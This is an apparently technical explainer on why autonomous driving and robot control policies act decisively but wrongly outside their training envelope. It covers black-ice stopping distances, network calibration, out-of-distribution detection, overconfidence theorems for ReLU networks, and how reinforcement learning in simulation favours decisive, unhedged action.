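# Confidence without reference: decisive errors by autonomous systems outside their training envelope

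## What does it mean to be confident outside the training envelope?

Autonomous systems such as driverless cars, delivery drones and warehouse robots act with little or no human supervision. Many now choose their actions using a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Engineers train these policies largely in simulators, where a crash does no damage, but no simulator covers everything that happens on a real road. A policy's training envelope is the range of observations, dynamics and situations covered by its training. Outside that envelope, the policy still produces a command at every step, and that command can be decisive but wrong.

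A car whose policy learned to drive on simulated dry roads might meet a patch of black ice at 50 km/h. Black ice is a thin, transparent layer that forms when water refreezes on dark asphalt. It looks at most a little shinier or wetter than the surrounding road, and Handwerk (2026), in *What is black ice?*, warns drivers not to count on spotting every patch. The car may slow early and gently and get across. It may brake late and hard, as it would on dry asphalt, and slide. Or it may stop for hazards that do not exist, such as ordinary puddles. The late, hard braking is the failure that matters most here, because the car commits fully to a manoeuvre that its tyres cannot carry out.

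Stopping distances show the size of the error. On a level road, a car that uses all the available grip stops in a distance $d = v^2 / (2 \mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, which measures the grip between tyre and road. In *A statistical forecast model for road surface friction*, Hippi, Juga and Nurmi (2010) put $\mu$ at about 0.8 on a dry Finnish road, about 0.5 in the lowest readings on a wet one, and close to 0.1 on ice covered by a film of water. For *Analysis of the Impact of Invisible Road Icing on Selected Parameters*, Kurczyński and Zuska (2022) ran braking tests with a Ford Transit minibus that had summer tyres and working anti-lock brakes. A driver made ten emergency stops on each surface, and the researchers calculated the stopping distances from the measured speed and deceleration.

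| Surface | Friction coefficient (Hippi and colleagues) | Computed stop from 50 km/h | Minibus, from about 50 km/h (Kurczyński and Zuska) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | about 0.8 | 12 m | 12.4 m |
| Wet asphalt | about 0.5 at worst | 20 m | 11.1 m |
| Ice | about 0.1 with water on top | 98 m | 46.4 m (black ice) |

The minibus stopped about as well on wet asphalt as on dry, so a policy that treats a wet-looking road like a dry one will usually still stop the vehicle in time. On the invisible ice, the minibus needed nearly four times the distance to stop. A car that starts to brake 20 m before an obstacle would stop well short of it on asphalt but hit it at about 38 km/h on that ice.

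### How a policy learns, and what it never learns

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from reward. The simulator supplies an observation, such as the car's position and speed and a picture of the road, and the network computes a command. The simulator then computes where the car would be a fraction of a second later, and a reward function written by the engineers scores the result. The training algorithm adjusts the network to make commands that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of millions of times. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, the network outputs an acceleration and a steering rate, and the reward balances accurate tracking against smooth driving and obedience to constraints.

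*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns to each state $s$ a probability distribution over actions $a$. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of future rewards, where a factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation is taken over the states that the simulator generates. If the simulator never generates ice, ice contributes nothing to the expected value, so training neither rewards nor penalises anything the policy would do on ice.

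Imitation learning also leaves a network's behaviour unspecified in situations missing from its training data. Engineers record what an expert, either a human driver or a conventional controller, does in response to each observation, then train the network until its outputs match the expert's. If the recordings include no icy roads, they don't specify what the network should do on icy roads. The network will still act there, because it computes an action for any input of the right shape.

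Driving on ice is hard to simulate accurately for training. *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026) explains that simulators with accurate vehicle physics need too much computation for large-scale training, while fast ones simplify the physics where driving gets difficult, such as in the passage from dry asphalt to ice. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* lists tyre temperature, inflation pressure, road surface and load among the things that alter how a vehicle responds, and says that modelling all of them accurately is infeasible. This leaves a simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how the simulator and the real world look and behave.

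The usual remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers train a system across many randomly varied simulators, hoping the real world falls within the variation. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, used it to train a policy that held a real one-tenth-scale car in controlled drifts. Randomization widens the training envelope, but the envelope still has limits, and the engineers choose what to vary.

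### Three things that people call confidence

Suppose the car on the ice has a perception network that labels the road "wet asphalt" with a probability of 97%, and another component that estimates a 99% chance of finishing the trip without a collision. The first figure expresses confidence in a prediction, and the second expresses confidence in future success at the whole task. Psychologists make much the same distinction between certainty in an answer and an estimate of one's own performance, as *When confidence and competence collide* (2017) explains. Roboticists call the estimate of success machine self-confidence, which *Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* describes as a robot's "self-trust in its functional abilities to accomplish assigned tasks". *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess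 it factor by factor.

Full braking held for two seconds looks confident to anyone watching, but the command may not be based on a probability. Decisiveness is a better word for how firmly a system commits to an action, measured by the size and persistence of its commands, whether or not it reports any confidence. Confidence can then refer only to the probability that a system assigns to its own prediction or success, if it produces one.

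Many control policies produce no measure of confidence. The driving policy in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment* outputs two numbers, and neither describes how likely the command is to be right, so there is no confidence figure that could fall when the road turns to ice. A policy of the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ does give probabilities, but they are the probabilities of selecting each action, which training algorithms use to try out alternatives. An action selected with a probability of 95% may still be a terrible one. Some training methods also fit a second network that estimates future reward, which is closer to an estimate of success, but the deployed system can act without that network, and engineers often leave it out.

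When a system reports a probability, the natural check is calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a network makes 1,000 predictions with 90% confidence, about 900 should be right. If only 700 are, the network is overconfident.

A well-calibrated network can still make confident errors, and its calibration can fail when conditions change. If 900 of 1,000 shiny patches of road are wet asphalt and 100 are ice, a network that labels every patch "wet asphalt, 90%" is perfectly calibrated but wrong about every patch of ice. If the car then moves somewhere colder, where half of the shiny patches are ice, the network still reports 90% but is right only half of the time. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general problem, noting that confidence measures rarely stay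 calibrated once conditions shift and that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know* (2025) quotes Aydemir, a researcher on truck vision, making a similar point about fog, poor light and partly hidden objects.

It also matters whether the system's uncertainty is aleatoric, due to chance in the world, or epistemic, due to missing knowledge. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain the difference with a die. Nobody can know what a fair die will show next, however many rolls they have watched, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether the die is loaded is epistemic, and a few hundred rolls would reduce it. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is with an ensemble, several models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to agree where the training data settle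 the answer. Elsewhere, many different functions fit the data equally well, and disagreement among the models is a sign of this.

The ice is hard to classify under this distinction. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, class a change in tyre friction as a knowledge gap, hence epistemic. That seems right as long as the camera image contains some cue that more winter training could teach the network to use. If ice and wet asphalt give identical images, more images will not help the network tell them apart, and the uncertainty is irreducible for that camera, though a different sensor could still reduce it. The Finnish friction readings came from roadside instruments that optically measure the layer of water, snow or ice.

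### Four ways out of the envelope

Engineers call an input or situation out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike those in the training data. How unlike it must be is a matter of judgment. Sinha and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of OOD and that many papers leave theirs implicit. Still, the examples in the literature fit fairly well into four groups.

The most familiar case is a change in appearance. For example, a drone has to fly at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The objects and their physics are the same, but the images look different.

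When the dynamics change, the scene may look entirely normal, but the same command has a different effect because the tyres have lost grip, the actuators have worn or the wind has changed. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a robot car whose policy received the car's position and velocity directly, so it did not have to interpret images. The simulator modelled drifting inaccurately, and the real car overshot its goal. Further training over 20 trials on the real car produced a policy that reached the goal faster and more precisely.

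New combinations of familiar things are harder to anticipate. Sinha and colleagues imagine a household robot that has learned to recognise cooking equipment partly from the kitchen behind it. The robot may fail to recognise a pan on a sofa, although it has encountered many of both.

Finally, the sensing itself can be faulty. Hodge and colleagues mention blurred cameras, sensor mountings that work loose and vibrate, and a software module that reports temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. (A reading of 30 is a hot day on one scale and a frost on the other.)

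Researchers in reinforcement learning often use a coarser division. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which change the transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the rule for what happens after a given action in a given state. *DEEDEE* (2025) uses the same division, giving sensor noise as an example of the first kind and altered wind or gravity as examples of the second. Snow is an anomaly of both kinds. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note that the first snowfall a car encounters makes the road more slippery and also changes how it looks. Black ice is worse than snow because it changes the dynamics but barely changes how the road looks. The clearest evidence of it may come only after the car brakes and slows less than it should.

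These boundaries need not match the operational design domain (ODD) in the safety documents. The ODD is the set of conditions in which the designer declares that the system may operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, so the designer never claimed that the detector would handle it. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may never have learned it from only a handful of training images. The model can also miss a sign because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score and the network did not learn that sign.

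A self-driving car can be within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its designer has approved, but outside its training envelope. A designer who specifies "city streets, up to 50 km/h, all year round" has included winter in the ODD. If the simulator had only dry streets, a car driving on ice is still within its ODD, even though its policy never trained on ice. Conversely, a policy may have trained on plenty of simulated snow while the designer, out of caution, forbids driving in it. Checking that a car is within its ODD therefore doesn't show whether its policy has trained on similar conditions.

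### A working definition

"Confidence without reference" is a descriptive phrase for what happens on the ice, not an established technical term. Researchers speak of overconfidence, OOD failure or, in the case of Sinha and colleagues, a model used outside its domain of competence. As a working definition, a system shows confidence without reference when it commits to an action that nothing in its training or sensing supports. Because many policies report no probability, "confidence" here has to include plain decisiveness. A policy that has learned to ease off the brakes when the wheels slip has support from sensing, even on a surface that is new to it.

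A system can be slightly or far outside its training envelope, and *SceneFactory* (2026) provides a mild example. It used a driving simulator with physics-based vehicle dynamics to compare a policy trained only on dry roads with one that had spent 10% of its training on wet roads and received information about the weather. On moderately wet roads, in 64 traffic scenes not used in training, both succeeded about 78% of the time, but the dry-only policy left less room to avoid a crash. The average peak deceleration needed to avoid one rose from 50.2 m/s² on dry roads to 58.7 on wet roads for the dry-only policy, while it fell from 37.1 to 27.8 for the other. (Tyres on that wet surface can deliver only about 8 m/s², so these figures show how little room the cars had, not how hard they braked.) Only one copy of each policy was trained, so part of the difference may be chance, and wet asphalt is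 much less slippery than ice. Still, the example is a reason not to judge a policy by its success rate alone, because actions that its training doesn't support often work.

A needless stop can reflect caution or a confident mistake. Some systems become more cautious when their inputs get worse. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one driving policy drove far more conservatively, and collided much less, once the simulator replaced its clean overhead view of the road with a degraded one, although the policy was still training and may have learned the caution. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report on research by MIT and the driverless-car company Motional, describes a test car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped again at the same spot. The network's internal signal for a stopped vehicle was strongly active,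 although no vehicle was there. Under the working definition, this is the same kind of error as the slide on the ice, because the car acted firmly on something that was not in front of it, though the consequences were milder.

The same test car also stopped safely for a cyclist, but here its outward behaviour was misleading in the other direction. The main planning network had hardly registered the bicycle and had planned a path that led to a collision, and a separate backup system stopped the car. That backup was a fallback, a simpler or safer behaviour that a system switches to when it should no longer trust its policy. Engineers call the component that triggers the switch a runtime monitor. It watches the system in operation and signals when the system's decisions may be unreliable.

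## Do neural networks grow more confident or less as inputs become unfamiliar?

The simplest runtime monitor would track the confidence that a network already reports and trigger the fallback when it drops. This only works if confidence drops as inputs become unfamiliar. A well-known theorem shows confidence rising towards 100%, while later experiments found that it generally falls. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. Neither directly addresses control policies.

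### Why confidence can rise towards certainty

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of such a network consists of weighted sums and fixed offsets. A classifier of this kind produces one score $f_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

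$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so confidence depends only on the differences between scores.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. For a given input, each unit is either on or off, and as long as no unit switches, the network follows one linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$, with one row of $V$ for each class. The points where units switch divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

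Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $t$ moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, every score is a linear function of $t$. Unless the top classes have exactly the same slope, the highest score's margin over the others grows without limit and its softmax probability tends to 1. An exact tie requires either a direction that a random choice would hit with probability zero or two identical rows in $V$, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

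Suppose a classifier has two classes whose scores differ by $0.5t$ when the input is scaled by a factor of $t$. Its confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$, which is 0.62 at $t=1$, 0.993 at $t=10$ and 0.99995 at $t=20$. Scaling the input makes it larger but adds no evidence about its class.

The standard repair for an overconfident classifier is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the scores by a constant $T$, the temperature, before they apply the softmax, and they choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities fit best on a held-out set of familiar examples. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class comes first. In the example, a temperature of 10 turns the score difference into $0.05t$:

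| Scale $t$ | Confidence | Confidence with $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 200 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

With this temperature, the classifier reaches the same near-certainty at scale 200 instead of scale 20, but it is almost useless at scale 1. No finite temperature prevents the near-certainty, because a difference that grows without limit still does so when divided by a constant. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low doesn't help either, since its confidence on these inputs is high.

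Not every classifier behaves this way. In a radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of bumps, $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, centred on the training examples $x_l$. Far from all the examples the bumps vanish, the scores all approach zero, and the softmax gives each class a probability near $1/K$. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. The confidence lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training example reaches

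$$\frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{\alpha}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 100$, a distance of 2.7 brings the confidence to within one percentage point of 10%.

### How far the theorem reaches

Many current networks use smoother units than the ReLU, and the proof doesn't automatically apply to them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured the output of a network of GELUs, a popular smooth unit. The output kept growing in magnitude on both sides, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side and becomes linear on the other.

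Layer normalisation makes more of a difference. It rescales a network's features to a standard size, which keeps the scores computed from them within fixed limits. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide, fully trained networks, a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The paper also reports experiments with small networks trained on three simple curves. Outside the training data, the plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of the normalised networks soon levelled off. But bounded scores can still produce high confidence. In the two-class example, a score difference capped at 10 would allow a confidence of 0.99995.

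Those small networks produced a number instead of class probabilities, which makes them more like a controller. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose network turns camera images into motor voltages. If a pixel is brighter than any in training, the voltage could become extreme. Straight-line extrapolation can also produce errors that don't look extreme. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If a network learned it on dry asphalt at up to 50 km/h and its last linear piece follows the slope at 50 km/h, it will predict 37 m at 100 km/h, where the formula in the previous section gives 49 m.

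Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They scaled up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident in each one, to test how much protection this limit gives. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. On both networks, and on two others, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. Unfamiliar images with permitted pixel values can therefore also produce high confidence, although the researchers had deliberately searched for these ones.

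### Two repairs in training

If rescaling the scores afterwards can't cure the problem, the alternative is to change the network or its training. The remedy that Hein and colleagues proposed, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), mixes noise images into the training data and penalises any confidence on them. For each noise image, the algorithm first searches nearby, changing pixels by up to 0.3, for the version that gets the highest confidence, and then trains on that version. On CIFAR-10, the mean confidence changed as follows:

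| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Ordinary training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| New images from CIFAR-10 itself | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

The remedy did not reduce accuracy (test error fell from 8.87% to 8.44%), and it worked almost perfectly on noise but did not help on photographs of unfamiliar objects and classrooms. A driverless car is much more likely to meet an unfamiliar object than a screen of noise, so the two middle rows matter most for driving. The theorem also still applied, since scaling up the input eventually produced near-certainty, though at a median factor of 45.3 instead of 8.1. For a network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the factor did not change.

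Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, changed the network instead, by adding an extra class that stands for "none of these". Earlier researchers had tried this, but the score of an ordinary extra class grows linearly like the others and may lose to one of them far from the data. The new method, PreLoad, computes the extra score from the squares of the features in the last layer:

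$$z_{K+1} = w^\top G(x)^2 + b, \quad \text{with every component of } w \text{ positive}$$

When the features grow in proportion to $t$, the ordinary scores grow like $t$ and the extra class's score grows like $t^2$, so the extra class eventually has the highest score.

"In the end" can be a long way off. If the top ordinary score is $0.5t$ and the extra score is $0.01t^2$, the extra class takes over at scale 50, and at scale 20 the classifier is still over 99% confident in its ordinary answer. Training has to close that gap, and for this Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random images as examples of the extra class. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs got through. With noise scaled up 10,000 times, at least 99.4% got past an ordinary network and none got past PreLoad, on all five datasets that they tried. On realistic unfamiliar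 images, the share fell from 51.1% to 6.0% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 25.9% for CIFAR-100. That is a large improvement, but a quarter of the strange images still passed as familiar in the harder case. (Detectors built on network outputs get a fuller treatment in a later section.)

### The evidence for falling confidence

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, questioned the common belief that networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They compared each network's outputs with its optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data. For a network trained to predict a number using squared error, it is the average of the training targets.

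The experiments covered eight datasets, with image and text networks and three different loss functions. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new customers. A separate small model, trained to tell each test set apart from the training data, measured how unfamiliar the set was. The easier a test set was to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant. Classifiers therefore generally became less confident as inputs became unfamiliar. Networks that also predicted their own margin of error predicted a wider one, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that outputs shrink towards zero.

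This happens because the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies the features from the previous layer by a matrix of weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tends to leave the weights sensitive to the few directions along which the training examples vary. The features of an unfamiliar image point partly in other directions, so they shrink with each multiplication until the biases dominate the output. Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated digits and noisy photographs. The features got smaller in the later layers, and less of them lay in the directions that the weights respond to. When the researchers set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining biases produced something close to the optimal constant.

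They then used this drift to make a classifier abstain. A correct answer on a CIFAR-10 image scored +1, a wrong one −4 and an abstention 0, so answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds 80%. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option, and the system took the option with the highest prediction. Choosing any one of the ten classes without looking at the image scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions drifted towards these values and the system abstained more often.

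A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained. "Abstain" is never the right class, so the constant output that the classifier drifts towards gives it no weight. Across four datasets, the classifier and the reward predictor earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. The networks could drift in the same way and still behave in opposite ways, depending on what they had learned to predict.

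Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial inputs, altered slightly to cause errors, made a digit classifier's features larger instead of smaller and moved its outputs away from the constant. A network that estimated ages from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but away from it when they were speckled with noise. It gave the speckled faces higher ages, and the researchers suspect it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes a similar cause for overconfidence more generally. Networks often rely on fine visual detail as a shortcut, and changes in weather, lighting or sensors mostly alter that detail.

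### Why the two results are compatible

The two-class example can accommodate both findings if $t$ is read as the size of the features that reach the last layer, with confidence still $1/(1+e^{-0.5t})$. Scaling up the input makes $t$ grow, and confidence tends to 1. For most strange images $t$ shrinks, and confidence falls toward its value at $t = 0$, which is 0.5, an even split between the classes. Which happens depends on the kind of shift. A sensor reading far larger than any in training tends to enlarge the features, while an image of normal brightness with odd contents tends to lose signal as it passes through the network. An odd image can still enlarge the features if it matches the directions the weights respond to, as the speckled faces apparently did.

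Distance also matters, because the theorem describes only the limit, and confidence can fall over a long stretch before that. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis covered only inputs of length 1 or less, and most of the networks in it had no biases. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every score by 10. Such a network could lose the signal of a strange input of ordinary size and still become almost certain about that input if it were scaled up far enough.

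The drift towards the constant is also an average trend across whole test sets, and single inputs can depart from it. A mean confidence of 0.60 might come from images that all score about 0.60, or from one half at 0.99 and the other half at 0.21. A braking decision depends on the images of the next second or two, and a reassuring average doesn't help if those images score 0.99.

Both patterns appear in the ordinary-training column of the table above. Mean confidence was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, as Kang and colleagues later found, except on noise that the researchers had altered to raise it, where it was 1.000. Even the lower values are much too high. The classifier only has classes for animals and vehicles, so it can't be right about a house number, yet its mean confidence on house numbers was 80%.

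This suggests that the risk for a robot depends partly on the sensor. Camera images stay within a fixed range, so the network's output is more likely to drift towards the constant. Speeds, forces and temperatures have no such range, and a fault can multiply their readings. Standardisation, which divides each reading by its typical variation in training, can make this worse. If a wheel-slip signal hardly varied in a simulator with only dry roads, a moderate real slip could reach the network as a value 20 times larger than usual.

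### What recent measurements add

A network can become less confident and more overconfident at the same time. Suppose it is 95% confident and right 95% of the time on clear images, but 80% confident and right half of the time in fog. Its confidence has dropped by 15 percentage points and its accuracy by 45. To calculate the expected calibration error, the usual summary measure of miscalibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The measure counts gaps in either direction, so it may fall only because a network is no longer underconfident.

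In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large-scale comparison of calibration under data shift. According to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), recalibration after training fell short, while ensembles stayed better calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that calibration in that study worsened even where models kept some of their accuracy.

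In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older networks with three more recent ones on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. They also tested the networks on two sets of new photographs and on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, which covered 19 kinds of damage, such as fog, snow and blur, at five levels of severity. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident as the damage increased. The recent ones were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094 on those images, even though it was right 86.2% of the time. As the images got worse, the recent networks moved towards good calibration or slight overconfidence, so their calibration error fell. In every network, old or recent, confidence rose relative to accuracy.

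Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images, where it cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. On EVA, another recent network, it raised the error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of damage and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with no scaling. A likely reason is that correcting an underconfident network takes a temperature below 1, which sharpens its probabilities. This removes the underconfidence that would have offset the rise in overconfidence on damaged images.

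The improvement in recent networks may also depend on their training data. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the same designs on skin images and tested them on damaged versions, calibration error again rose with classification error, for both old and new designs. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes more from training on vast amounts of similar data than from the design. This is a concern for robotics, where the final training often uses a much narrower set of images.

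Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changes that occur in practice, such as a different hospital scanner or a new location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. For single models, the most effective step was to include unrelated images, here photographs of textures, when fitting the temperature. About one texture image for every ten familiar ones was usually enough. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, but adding texture images often made their calibration worse. The gains under shift often came with poorer calibration on familiar data.

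The most recent paper, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026), introduces a new calibration method and reports lower error than most rival methods at every level of damage to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. The recent work shows that engineers can reduce overconfidence under the shifts they test, but it gives no guarantee for untested shifts, and all of it concerns classifiers rather than controllers.

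### When the default answer is a command

Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work, so applying their result to driving is an inference. The inference is worrying because, in a control task, the constant output can itself be a decisive command.

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings in which the road is straight 90% of the time, with the rest split evenly between left and right bends. If training penalises squared error, the best constant answer is the average steering angle, which is about zero. On a road unfamiliar enough to remove most of the signal the network relies on, its steering output would drift towards zero and stay there until the road became familiar again. A similar average for the pedals would roughly hold the car's usual speed. Nobody would notice the problem on a straight road, but in a bend the car would leave the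 road without any large or erratic command to warn of the failure.

A network that chooses between "left", "straight" and "right" could even output high confidence as it drifted towards the constant. The drift leads to low confidence only when the classes are fairly balanced, as in CIFAR-10, where the constant gives each class 10%. With the driving data above, the constant gives 90% to "straight", so a runtime monitor that triggers the fallback below 80% confidence would let the command through even though the network had almost stopped using the camera image.

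The abstention test suggests one remedy, making the default answer cautious. The later section on training for caution covers agents that can ask for help. The default is harder to predict in reinforcement learning than in imitation learning, because there is no fixed set of correct commands to average and the default depends on which actions earned reward in the simulator.

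## Why does training in simulation produce decisive action rather than hesitation?

Reinforcement learning makes a policy more likely to repeat whatever earned reward in the simulator, and hesitation seldom earns any. Four mechanisms contribute to this. First, the simulated task hides no information that would make doubt useful. Second, the strongest command is often the best one. Third, choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates favours overestimates. Fourth, optimisation finds places where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. Each mechanism can act without the others, so correcting one may leave a policy as decisive and mistaken as before.

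### Training that never needs doubt

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which consist of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The agent always observes the full state. Every standard MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. This is because some action in each state has the highest expected future reward, and mixing in other actions can't raise the average. Remembering earlier steps can't help, because the current state contains everything relevant. An agent can therefore act optimally in training without ever hedging, checking or revising a decision.

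Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, showed that such a policy can be a poor choice in new situations, even ones from the same source as the training situations. They imagine a robot zookeeper looking for the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. In the training zoos, the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so going straight to the enclosure on the map always beats peeking. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should peek in new zoos, but training has taught it to follow the map.

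The map shows exactly where the otters are, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. The location is still uncertain for a robot that hasn't learned to read every map. Ghosh and colleagues model this with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent observes only part of the state. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, the hidden part is which environment the agent is in. Each episode begins with a random draw of one environment $M$ from all those consistent with the training data $D$, weighted by how probable they are. The agent never observes which one it got. A policy's expected reward in new situations is then

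$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected reward in environment $M$. The equality requires the starting assumptions about which environments are likely to be right. Ordinary training maximises reward only in the environments it has, as if no others were possible.

To test the idea, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a guessing game. The agent sees a small picture of an item of clothing and has to name its category. It loses one point for each wrong answer and keeps guessing on the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained a standard agent on 10,000 pictures and gave it an example of every possible guess on every picture, so a lack of exploration can't explain the result. On new pictures, the agent either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer on every turn.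 Two variants matched it on the training pictures and did better on new ones. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

Suppose an agent gets 90% of new pictures right at the first attempt, has no limit on guesses and discounts each later penalty by a factor of 0.99. Repeating a wrong answer forever costs $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$ points. That happens with one picture in ten, so the average cost is 10 points. An agent that tries another label after a mistake, and gets it right the second time, loses only 0.1 points on average. Both agents are equally accurate at the first guess. (With a limit of 20 guesses and no discounting, the averages would be 2 and 0.1.)

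An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has tried, but it can vary its answers. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that, without discounting, it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the label is right. If two labels have chances of 90% and 10%, the agent should choose them 75% and 25% of the time, and it will make 0.6 wrong guesses on average. The best behaviour under uncertainty is thus either to remember and adapt or to be somewhat random, and training in a fully observed problem requires neither.

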